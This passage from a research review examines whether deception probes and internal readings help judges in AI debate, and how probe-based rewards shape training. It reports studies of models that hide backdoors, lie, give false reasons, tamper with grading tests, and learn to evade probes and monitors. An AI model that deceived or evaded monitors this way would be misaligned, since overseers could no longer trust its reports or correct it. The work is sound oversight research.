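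Real judges, however, make systematic mistakes. If long answers fool the judge, a probe trained on her labels will learn to treat length as a sign of honesty. The probe will then share her errors, and its agreement with her will be weak evidence that she is right. Better labels could therefore make the probe more accurate but less independent of the judge. Researchers could reduce this risk by checking a sample of the labels with a method other than debate.

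Debaters could also explain internal evidence that the judge cannot read alone. A list of A's activations means nothing to the engineer, and without that list B might have no evidence of a backdoor. But if B can point out that a certain pattern appears whenever A processes the password-reset function, and the engineer can then examine that function, the activations and the argument together reveal something that neither reveals alone, as with the two witnesses who each saw one coin. With invented numbers, if accuracy were 50% with neither, 50% with the raw activations, 75% with debate and 90% with both, the interaction would be +15 points. Experiments would need to test whether judges actually decide better with such evidence.

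To detect either effect, researchers would have to reserve any probe trained on debate labels for the condition that combines debate and probes. The probe-only condition needs the best probe they can train without debates. If they used the debate-trained probe in both conditions, they would credit the probe alone with a gain that depends on debate.

### What debaters with the same knowledge can add

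The value of debate also depends on who is debating. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, asks how much two debaters gain by pooling what they know. The theory represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a shared space of possible answers. A further direction, w, represents what the judge is looking for. The best score a model can reach alone is the length of the part of w that lies within its own directions. If A is the better model, with score K, and B's additional directions capture a further part of w with length η, debate improves on A alone by:

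Δ = √(K² + η²) − K

This is Pythagoras' theorem, because B's additional knowledge is at right angles to A's. If K is 0.8, debate adds 0.006 when η is 0.1 and 0.2 when η is 0.6, so a sixfold increase in B's private knowledge makes debate about 32 times as valuable. The gain grows with the square of η when η is much smaller than K, and is roughly equal to η when η is much larger. If both models have the same knowledge, η is 0 and debate adds nothing.

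Competition can also stop debaters from pooling what they know. Suppose the best answer scores 0.9 but needs contributions from both models, while an answer that each can defend separately scores 0.6. In Young's game, if a debater's bonus for defending its own position exceeds the 0.3 difference, both withhold their contributions and the judge gets the worse answer.

Young acknowledges that the theory rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that scores are linear, both models represent answers in the same space, the debaters play perfectly and the judge scores every answer correctly. The perfect judge assumption matters most here, because debate is meant to help judges who make mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model played both solver and critic, so the two had essentially the same knowledge, yet adding the critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer.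 The zero in Young's formula means that copies have no knowledge to pool, but they may still help a judge see what they both know.

Young remarks that the "probe" in this theory is a second model with different training data, not an interpretability tool. An actual probe cannot supply knowledge that A lacks, but it might reveal knowledge that A and its copy both have and withhold. Probes may therefore be most valuable in debates between copies, which are the easiest to arrange and the most vulnerable to collusion.

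### Why a different instrument can beat a second opinion

A company that distrusts its judge could ask her to judge again, or hire another, instead of adding a probe. If three judges were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time, almost as often as the probe in the example. But judges who read the same transcript tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues cite a panel of nine leading AI models whose verdicts contained only about as much information as two independent votes.

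*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains the limit with a theory of what observers can tell apart. An observer divides all possible situations into groups, and situations in the same group look identical to that observer. In one example, each worked solution to a problem has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 combinations. A judge who reads only the final answer can distinguish ten groups, and asking her again or adding another judge who reads only the answer doesn't increase that number. An observer who reads only the reasoning can distinguish just two groups, but that observer and the judge together can tell all 20 combinations apart. In general, another observer adds a distinction only by separating at least two situations that all the existing observers confuse.

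More judges reading the same transcript therefore cannot tell whether B raises no objection because the login program is safe or because B is hiding a backdoor. A probe can distinguish the two cases, but only if its reading differs between them. If the reading is the same, the model may still represent the difference in a way the probe doesn't detect, so a negative reading does not show that B is hiding nothing.

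Mahran assumes that an observer's response depends only on what it perceives at that moment, and that it either can or cannot tell two situations apart. Real probes are noisier, and their scores for lies and honest answers overlap. The theory also leaves out the benefit of averaging several votes, so it does not show that repeated judging is useless. Telling more situations apart does not guarantee a better verdict either. In the example where half of all claims are false, adding the debate to the probe splits the claims into four groups instead of two, but the best verdict on every claim stays the same.

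In a debate, A controls one of the judge's sources, the text it writes. If the judge checks all her sources against one another, A can use its text to hide only the differences that every other source misses. A probe can therefore limit what A can hide, as long as A cannot also shape the activations the probe reads.

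## Do judges decide better when they are shown a model's internals?

A search up to December 2026 found no experiment in which the judge of a debate saw readings of the debaters' activations, although Hubinger described such a debate in 2020. The evidence is therefore indirect. In some experiments, a judge or investigator had access to a model's internals, but no second model argued the other side. In others, two models debated, but the extra evidence came from something other than their internals or was not shown to the judge.

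### A monitor with and without probe scores

The closest test replaces the judge with a monitor, an AI model that reads another model's response and rates how deceptive it is. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the monitor under two conditions. In the black-box condition, it read only the response. In the white-box condition, it also received a deception probe's scores for individual word pieces and could reason about them before answering.

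The probes came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' experiments. The responses came from five tests: role-playing scenarios, insider trading, deliberate underperformance on questions about dangerous knowledge, lies mixed with many honest claims, and programming solutions that sometimes contained a backdoor. The monitor usually did better with the probe scores, though the researchers describe the improvement as "weak but encouraging". The exception was the programming test, where it did better without them.

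Unfortunately for the engineer, that exception covers the login program, which may contain a backdoor. One possible reason for the exception is that the probes were trained on short statements and role-play, while a backdoor is code and need not state anything false.

When the researchers averaged a probe's scores over a whole response, the best probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.94 across the five tests. This simple average and the monitor that saw the scores were the two strongest methods. But the probes were poor at identifying which statement in a response was deceptive, which limits how a debate judge could use the scores. She often needs to know whether a single statement is honest, such as A's claim that another function deletes expired codes. From a high score for A's whole speech, she could conclude only that something in it may be dishonest.

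Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in 2024, and later models are much better at reading transcripts. A stronger monitor might need the probe scores less, or it might use them better.

In the lie-detection competition of July 2026, EleutherAI's detector improved from 0.832 to 0.890 in balanced accuracy and from 0.926 to 0.945 in AUROC with access to the suspect models' internals. SAIN Groningen, the team that overtook it on the last day, saw a similar improvement in AUROC, from roughly 0.95 with text to 0.97 with internals.

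Probes probably contributed little to EleutherAI's gain. In the white-box version, EleutherAI showed the suspect model its own conversation, asked it whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This self-check had the same weight as the text-based score on every example. A probe on activations was used only when the model had used tools and the text-based checker had found no factual claim to check. EleutherAI gave the probe a small role because its probes kept failing on unfamiliar data. When it later ran five of them on 28 varied test sets, each probe rated lies as more honest than truthful answers on at least one unfamiliar set.

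The gain also varied between suspect models. On the harder of the competition's two datasets, access to internals raised the AUROC for one model from 0.872 to 0.932 but lowered it for another from 0.923 to 0.905.

On the other hand, text-only methods benefited from the judge often being able to rely on its own knowledge. EleutherAI chose 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B could reliably answer, and paired every question with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know. Although the reply contained no clue, three AI judges could partly tell when it was a lie, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge model could answer the question itself was an even better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much the same text, so they tend to know the same things. The competition may therefore understate what internals would add in the login case, where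 the judge lacks that knowledge.

### Readings from the debaters and from the judge

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) recorded log-probabilities from models in a debate but did not show them to a judge. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to a word piece it wrote. A probability of 90% gives −0.11, and a probability of 10% gives −2.30. Log-probabilities describe the model's output, so they reveal less about its internal workings than activations do, but the transcript does not show them.

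In the experiment, one copy of GPT-4o-mini argued that a student essay deserved a score in a certain range, and another copy criticized the argument. GPT-5-mini then rated the reasoning of both and flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or contradictions. Log-probabilities separated the flagged responses from the others with an AUROC of 0.804 for the first copy and 0.634 for the critic. Their correlation with the rated quality of the reasoning averaged 0.335 for the first copy and 0.177 for the critic.

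These figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many ways of summarizing the log-probabilities and reported the best result for each role. The labels were another model's judgments, and all the debates were about essays. Confidence is also different from honesty, since a debater may write a well-prepared lie confidently.

The difference between the roles is more likely to matter for other designs. In the middle of a typical response, the critic's word pieces had probabilities about 0.05 lower than those of the model it was criticizing. Software that flagged low confidence at the same threshold for both roles would flag the critic more often, even though the critic's objections are what the judge most needs to weigh fairly. A deception probe could have the same problem, so anyone who adds one to a debate should measure its error rates separately for each role.

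If the judge is an AI model, researchers can probe its activations too. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports tests of 64 open models that judged other models' answers. On pairs of answers designed to mislead, a small probe on the judge's activations agreed with human preferences more often than the judge's verdict did. This advantage largely disappeared when judges graded answers against a rubric and there were no misleading surface features. An AI judge that is misled by length or style may therefore still represent in its activations which answer is better. Probing the judge could correct some failings that a probe on the debaters does not address, though comparing two answers is simpler than judging a debate, and the method cannot be used on human judges.

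### When an accurate tool doesn't help its user

A tool can give its user accurate information without improving the user's decisions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AuditBench* with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers had trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each set.

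The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had no access to internals. The tool used a helper model to write many varied text openings, had the suspect model continue them outside the usual chat format, and gave the investigator the continuations.

The five white-box tools did less well, and their value depended on how the suspect models had been trained to hide their behaviour. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had then received milder training against confession. The investigator did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone on models with stricter training against confession, and a debater with something to hide may be more like these models.

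Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by checking whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to help the investigator, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons for it:

- The investigator often neglected a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simple text-completion tool, it never used it.
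- Noisy tools led it astray. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.
- It failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features with short labels, showed features about the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

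Debate might close part of this gap. The investigator had to come up with the right hypothesis itself, but a debate judge gets hypotheses from the debaters. If B claims the password-reset function has a backdoor, the engineer only has to decide whether a reading of A's activations supports that claim. Sheshadri and colleagues consider checking a hypothesis against evidence much easier than coming up with one.

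*Would This Change Your Answer?* tested that easier task, and the tools still didn't help. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE that finds odd behaviour in models and looks for its causes by editing the prompt. For instance, Gemma 3 27B said in 26 of 30 responses that a function call, randomNum(10, 2), returned values from 2 to 9, although it returns values from 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

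Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted such results. It read the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and gave the probability that the claim was true. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 points or less. In some conditions, the predictor could also call an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

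None of these tools beat reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool. The tools did influence the predictor's answers. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as generating an integer "between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. In other cases the output misled the predictor or left out what mattered, which offset the gains. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but for true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link between them in only 0.6% of cases.

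This is discouraging for a judge who wants to know why A wrote something, but it is weaker evidence about whether A believes what it wrote. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic mostly uses such tools to investigate what a model believed or knew, where nobody has a correct answer to check against. The causes in Karvonen and colleagues' tests were also visible in the prompt, so a careful reader could often guess them. In earlier tests where the same tools did help, researchers had trained a secret into the model, and it appeared in the activations as a concept absent from the conversation. A backdoor that A never mentions would be more like those secrets. Karvonen and colleagues still regard failure on simple, checkable questions as a bad sign for harder ones. They want future investigations to separate what a tool revealed from what the transcript already showed.

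### When a model gives false reasons

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues built 720 small models, some of which give false reasons for their answers, much as a dishonest debater might. Each model learned a hidden rule for answering yes or no from ten pieces of information. In one example, the model answers yes if oversight is low, logging is off and a risk score is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and the rest learned to give confident reasons unrelated to the rule, such as the user's trust score.

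An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others. It received either no further help, the model's explanation, or the output of one white-box tool. The average share of correct predictions was:

| Further help | Model explains truthfully | Model learned no explanation | Model misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
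| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Truthful explanations helped most, but misleading ones were worse than no help. Relevance patching helped in every condition. If truthful and misleading models were equally common and an agent couldn't tell them apart, it would be right 77.5% of the time with the explanations and 79.1% with relevance patching. The advantage is small, but it comes from a source that the false explanations did not affect.

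Relevance patching is one of a family of methods that estimate how much the model's decision depends on each piece of information. The other tools mostly showed what information the model represented, whether or not it affected the decision. This is a reason for caution about deception probes, which also read representations, but the evidence is indirect because Zhong and colleagues didn't test probes trained on labelled examples of deception.

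With three example decisions in the same experiment, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points when the model gave no explanation or a misleading one. With ten examples, as in the table, the improvement was about 4 or 5 points. The agent gained less from the model's internals when it could learn more from the model's behaviour, which suggests that the two kinds of evidence may be substitutes. If debate gives a judge the same kind of information as extra examples do, it could reduce the benefit of internal evidence. But debate may instead direct her to evidence she would not have found, in which case this result would not apply.

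### Internal evidence from the wrong case

Judges may also accept internal evidence just because it looks technical. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this with 60 passages from laws and other documents about AI. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote a report on each passage and cited evidence for its findings. The evidence could be notes on the text, readings of another model's activations as it processed the passage, or both. In a control condition, the model unknowingly received readings that belonged to a different passage. Five reviewers contributed to the evaluation, which scored the reports from 1 to 5:

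| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal readings from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The combination produced the most useful reports, which looks encouraging for hybrid designs. It made reports more useful in 17 cases and less useful in 3, with no difference in 40, but evidence misuse rose in all 60. The improvement may have come from having more material, since the combination contained about 23 items of evidence on average, compared with about 3 in the notes alone.

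More worryingly, the model cited almost as many items in the control condition, where they belonged to the wrong passage (9.65 per report), as when they belonged to the right one (10.13). In 39 of the 60 reports, it was largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the evidence, so a reader who checked only the conclusions would have missed the problem. Only 3 of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

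The setting favours text over internals, because the passage contains the right answer and a small model's activations add little to the text of a law. In the login case, the truth is much harder to tell from the text, so internals might help more. The danger in the control condition probably carries over to debate. A judge who reaches the right verdict from the arguments could credit the probe, and then trust it when the arguments are weaker.

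### A few checks can be worse than none

The experiment that comes closest to the format of a hybrid debate used no internals. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes debates about three fictional worlds, in which two copies of Llama 3.3 70B argued for a right and a wrong answer. Only the debaters could read the descriptions of the worlds. After the debate, the judge could ask another model a limited number of questions about whether the text supported a particular claim. The dishonest debater won this often:

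| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

The larger judge was wrong in about 30 of 318 debates when it could ask two questions, compared with 6 when it could ask none. The zero in the last row comes from only 39 debates, so the true error rate with 20 questions could still be several percent.

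The author read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions but wrongly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the answering model had rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. For example, a judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that it had paid and mentioned no dispute, but the model answered no. In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge instead checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, received a yes, and concluded that this debater had the better argument.

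Probe scores could cause both mistakes. A false alarm about one sentence could discredit an honest debater, just as the mistaken answer about the penalty did. And if A writes truthfully that the login program encrypts passwords, a probe should give that sentence a low deception score. A judge who saw only that score might trust A on everything else, including whether expired codes still work, though the score has no bearing on that.

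### More suspicion without better detection

A judge with more material may become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five AI models to judge restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one of them, and when it broke one, the models could always see a customer review that revealed the fault. The researchers varied only the account of how another model had supposedly reached the recommendation, from no account to a step-by-step description that presented every requirement as verified.

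They measured two things separately:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of bad recommendations that a reviewer rejects, and F is the share of good ones it rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, and a lower c means it rejects more readily.

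Between no account and the most detailed one, the reviewers' ability to tell good recommendations from bad (d′) rose only slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68, while their bias toward rejecting grew (c fell from −0.94 to −1.58). They caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations throughout, but the share of good ones they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. In the worst affected model, that share rose from 58% to 96%, and the model was as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one. Two Claude models changed much less.

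In about 60% of the wrong rejections, the reviewer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a piece of evidence described. Adding labels eliminated this complaint and sharply reduced wrong rejections, although three of the five models still rejected more good recommendations as the accounts grew longer. A debate judge would likewise need to know which statement each probe score refers to. This is hard to provide, because Parrack and colleagues found that probes work better on whole responses than on single statements.

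Whether the extra suspicion is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Out of 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, the detailed accounts led to 7 fewer missed faults and 105 more wrong rejections. Chen and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile only if a missed fault is at least 15 times as bad as a wrong rejection. A missed fault in a restaurant recommendation wouldn't be that serious, but a missed backdoor in a login program could easily be 15 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

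The reviewers already caught nearly every fault, so the experiment could hardly have shown an improvement in detection. It doesn't show whether more information would help a judge find a fault that is hard to see. The accounts were also the recommending model's own claims, so they are more like A's speeches than readings of A's activations. A long printout from an activation-to-text tool might cause the same suspicion, but the experiment didn't include one.

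### From AI monitors to people judging debates

The harms in these experiments probably carry over to debate more reliably than the gains, because a judge can misuse evidence in any format but benefits from a probe only if it still works on debate speeches. Those speeches are full of accusations, and the debater may be arguing for an assigned side.

Debate might also reduce the harms. In the fictional-worlds experiment, the judge asked its questions after the debaters had finished, so the honest debater could not point out that an answer was mistaken or that a confirmed claim was irrelevant. It could raise these objections if both sides were allowed to respond to a reading before the verdict. But a weak judge might not follow them, and the dishonest debater could use its response to try to explain away a correct alarm.

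It is also unclear whether human judges would behave like the AI models in these tests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, humans and weaker models reacted differently to debate itself, so evidence that confuses a weak AI judge may not confuse a person. Chen and colleagues' AI reviewers became too suspicious, but people could err in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely too heavily on automated advice. Yoo did not test whether human auditors would notice evidence from the wrong case.

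The four-condition experiment described earlier should therefore use both human and AI judges. It would also need a fifth condition, in which judges unknowingly receive probe readings from a different debate. If those readings changed their verdicts as much as the real ones did, the judges would be responding to the presence of a score rather than to what it measures.

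## What happens when probe readings help to decide a model's training reward?

In the probe experiments described so far, nobody used the readings to train the model, so the model could not adapt to them. Suppose a company trains a model by giving it 1 point for a true statement about a program, 2 points for a lie that a probe misses, and −1 point for a lie that the probe catches. If the probe catches 80% of lies, a lie earns 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 points on average, so honesty looks like the better policy.

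But the 80% catch rate comes from the lies the company used to test the probe. In training, a model can exploit a probe's errors just as it can exploit a judge's. If the lies the probe misses have something in common that the model can learn, the model will tell more of them, and the catch rate will fall. A judge who reads a probe score once doesn't have this problem. If the probe misses A's lie about the login program, the engineer makes one bad decision, but A doesn't learn from it.

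In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses the incentives of an AI agent that gains reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases the agent's reward on average, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as information about what the developer wants. A better monitor reduces the average reward from violations, but more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. Training the agent separately to behave well may not solve this, because an agent that can tell the two settings apart could learn to follow the rules in only one. The analysis is theoretical, and experiments suggest the outcome depends heavily on how the developer uses the monitor.

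### A probe that decides who checks an answer

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied an indirect use of a probe in training, which they call SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector). They assume that cheap reviewers prefer lies because they don't notice them, while costly reviewers recognize lies and reject them. The procedure is:

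1. Costly reviewers label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a probe on those labels.
3. The probe scores the remaining answers. Costly reviewers check the ones it flags, and cheap reviewers rate the rest.
4. The ratings determine which of two answers to the same question counts as the better one.
5. The model trains on these preferences.

Cundy and Gleave point out that simply showing a deception alarm to ordinary reviewers amounts to the same procedure, with one person in both roles. A debate judge who sees probe scores before giving a verdict would be in that position if the verdict set the debaters' reward.

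The researchers built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with some background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident and the deceptive one denies it. They used 5% of the questions to train the probe, 5% for the final test and the rest to train the model, usually Llama 3.1 8B.

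The probe had an AUROC of 0.993, probably because its training and test questions came from the same dataset. No people reviewed the answers. A fixed formula simulated both kinds of reviewer, and the costly one never made a mistake. The probe also had some protection from the model in training, because it read the original model's activations on answers that other models had written. The model in training could learn to write different answers but could not change the activations that determined the labels.

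### What the labels reward

The formula gives every answer a number of points. The last column shows a cheaper variant, SOLiD-Defer, which rejects flagged answers without any review.

| Answer | Points in SOLiD | Points in SOLiD-Defer |
|---|---|---|
| Lie, not flagged | 2 | 2 |
| Truth, not flagged | 1 | 1 |
| Truth, flagged | 1 | −1 |
| Lie, flagged | −1 | −1 |

If the truthful answer has T points and the lie has L, the chance that the label favours the truth is:

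P(truth preferred) = e^T / (e^T + e^L)

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth about 73% of the time, and a flagged lie beats it about 12% of the time. (The 2025 paper gives 5% for flagged lies, but its own formula yields 12%, which is also the figure in a later paper on SOLiD.) If the probe catches a share t of lies, the lie wins in this share of pairs:

0.73 × (1 − t) + 0.12 × t

This falls below one half when t exceeds roughly 38%. False alarms don't change that threshold in SOLiD, because a truthful answer keeps its 1 point when the costly reviewer checks it. In SOLiD-Defer, false alarms raise the threshold. If the probe's errors on the two answers are independent, the threshold is about 42% when the probe flags 10% of truthful answers, and about 64% when it flags half of them.

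However, passing 38% doesn't guarantee an honest model. It only means that under these labels, truth earns more reward than lies on average, which is enough if the model can't tell which lies the probe will miss. If it can tell, it earns the most reward by telling exactly those lies, since each is still worth 2 points and the truth only 1.

A company might still use this procedure because it catches more lies than random checks do with the same number of labels. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and the company trains a probe that catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of truthful answers. Training the probe and reviewing the flagged answers takes about 18,000 costly labels. If the company used those labels for random checks instead, it would catch only about 15% of lies, and a lie would earn about 1.5 points on average, more than a truthful answer would earn.

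### What made the trained models lie

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favour the preferred answer in each prewritten pair. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes its own answers, eight per question in this experiment, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If seven truthful answers earn 1 point each and an undetected lie earns 2, the average is 1.125, so training reinforces only the lie.

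Three of the trained models show how much the method mattered. The third column is calculated from the label formula.

| Method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Pairs in which the label favours the lie | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the second row, the labels favoured the truthful answer in most pairs, yet the model lied almost every time. With GRPO, the lying rate jumped to more than 85% once the probe's true positive rate fell below about 70 to 75%, almost double the 38% threshold. With DPO, the lying rate rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO trains the model on its own answers, favouring those that earned the most reward, while DPO trains it on only one prewritten pair per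 question.

The result also depended on how far training allowed the model to move from its starting point. GRPO maximizes:

reward − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the trained model's answer probabilities differ from a reference model's, and β sets the penalty for that difference. When the probe detected about 68% of lies and β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. As β increased, the lying rate fell toward zero. When the probe detected 91% of lies, β had much less effect.

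A strong penalty works partly because the reference model is already fairly honest, and it may also keep the trained model from learning useful things. Cundy and Gleave doubt that it would be practical for the largest models, since developers increasingly train reasoning models with a weak penalty (low β). When they gave the reward model the exact points for each answer, to simulate a more capable reward model, GRPO generally produced more lying at the same true positive rate.

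### Results with larger models

A larger model could do better because probes tend to be more accurate on it, or worse because its reward model learns more precisely which lies get past the probe. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model.

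The share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest when the probe caught 99% of lies during labelling. The 14% figure is rough because the largest model had few runs. Undetected lies clearly fell with model size only when the probe was accurate. For Llama, the trend was robust when the probe caught at least 80% of lies, and for Qwen, there was no significant trend at 70% or below.

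Larger reward models were better at favouring undetected lies, at least when the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer. But larger reference models lied less to begin with, which offset this. The favourable trend therefore depends partly on starting with an honest model, and it might not hold for one that already has a hidden aim.

The probe's training data also has to match the answers it labels. The researchers tried probes trained on other datasets of true and false statements. Models trained with these probes lied roughly as often as with the original probe, but the probes raised many more false alarms. On Qwen models, one of them flagged more than 30% of truthful answers at a setting that caught 90% of lies. False alarms were also common when the probe was trained on other models' answers and then labeled answers by the model in training. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it flagged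 more than half of the truthful answers at its most sensitive settings. A company would then be paying expensive reviewers mostly to check truthful answers.

SOLiD-Defer avoids that expense, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that it led to about as much undetected lying as full SOLiD, even with a probe that flagged roughly half of the truthful answers. The label formula helps explain why. If a probe catches 99% of lies and flags half of the truthful answers, SOLiD-Defer's labels still favour the truthful answer in about 69% of pairs, compared with 87% under SOLiD.

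All the lies in these experiments contradicted information in the conversation, so a careful reader could have spotted them. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test lies about hidden information, where they expect probes to have a greater advantage over monitors that read only the text. A would be telling this kind of lie if it concealed a backdoor it had planted.

### When a probe sets the reward directly

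A developer can also subtract reward whenever a probe fires during training, without first using the probe to label data. This is more dangerous because the model gets immediate feedback from the probe on its own answers. Taufeeque and colleagues studied such penalties in the Obfuscation Atlas (2026). According to a summary by Hollinsworth and colleagues, models could learn to hide their deception from the probe, but a strong enough KL penalty or probe penalty prevented this.

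In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda reached a less reassuring conclusion. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks where it could cheat by tampering with the tests that graded its code, agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, or adding invented facts to a biography. The model found these shortcuts without being prompted to. The monitors were a probe trained on data from other tasks and a larger AI model that read the answers.

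On the coding task, Wong and colleagues subtracted points from the reward when the monitor fired. Most of the ten runs with each monitor still ended in cheating. Models learned to evade both kinds of monitor, and the probe became less reliable as training changed the models' internals. Wong and colleagues note that this contradicts the Obfuscation Atlas, which had not found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause such changes. They had also used a KL penalty, so using one does not guarantee honesty. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and in the Obfuscation Atlas, Taufeeque and colleagues had primed their models to cheat, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

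The researchers made artificial monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time by reversing some of the correct labels at random. These monitors worked as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. The comparison showed that the problem with the real monitors was the pattern in their errors, which a model can learn to exploit in a way it can't with random errors.

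With the 90% monitor, cheating no longer earned more than honest attempts. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, but a 90% chance of losing 3 reduced that to 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25 points on average, allowing for wrong solutions and false alarms. A probe's accuracy before training therefore predicts poorly how well it will work as a source of reward, and the developer needs to know whether the probe's errors follow a pattern.

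Strong penalties reduced cheating but increased the risk of evasion. With the heaviest penalty, which grew with the monitor's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Weak penalties had little effect. Screening worked better for probes. In screening, the developer removes flagged answers from the training data instead of subtracting points. The probe stayed reliable on the model's internals, but the model still learned some kinds of cheating that the probe had never been able to detect. Screening did not help when the monitor read only text.

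The researchers then combined screening with probes, more sensitive thresholds, easier practice problems and a more capable text monitor. On the medical task, both kinds of monitor reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On the biography task, the improved text monitor eliminated cheating, while the improved probe lowered the cheating rate by only 9 percentage points. That probe had caught 68% of the cheating in its own training data but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during the model's training.

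### Google's accidental penalty

A penalty can also damage a source of evidence that the developer never meant to use for reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google now cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

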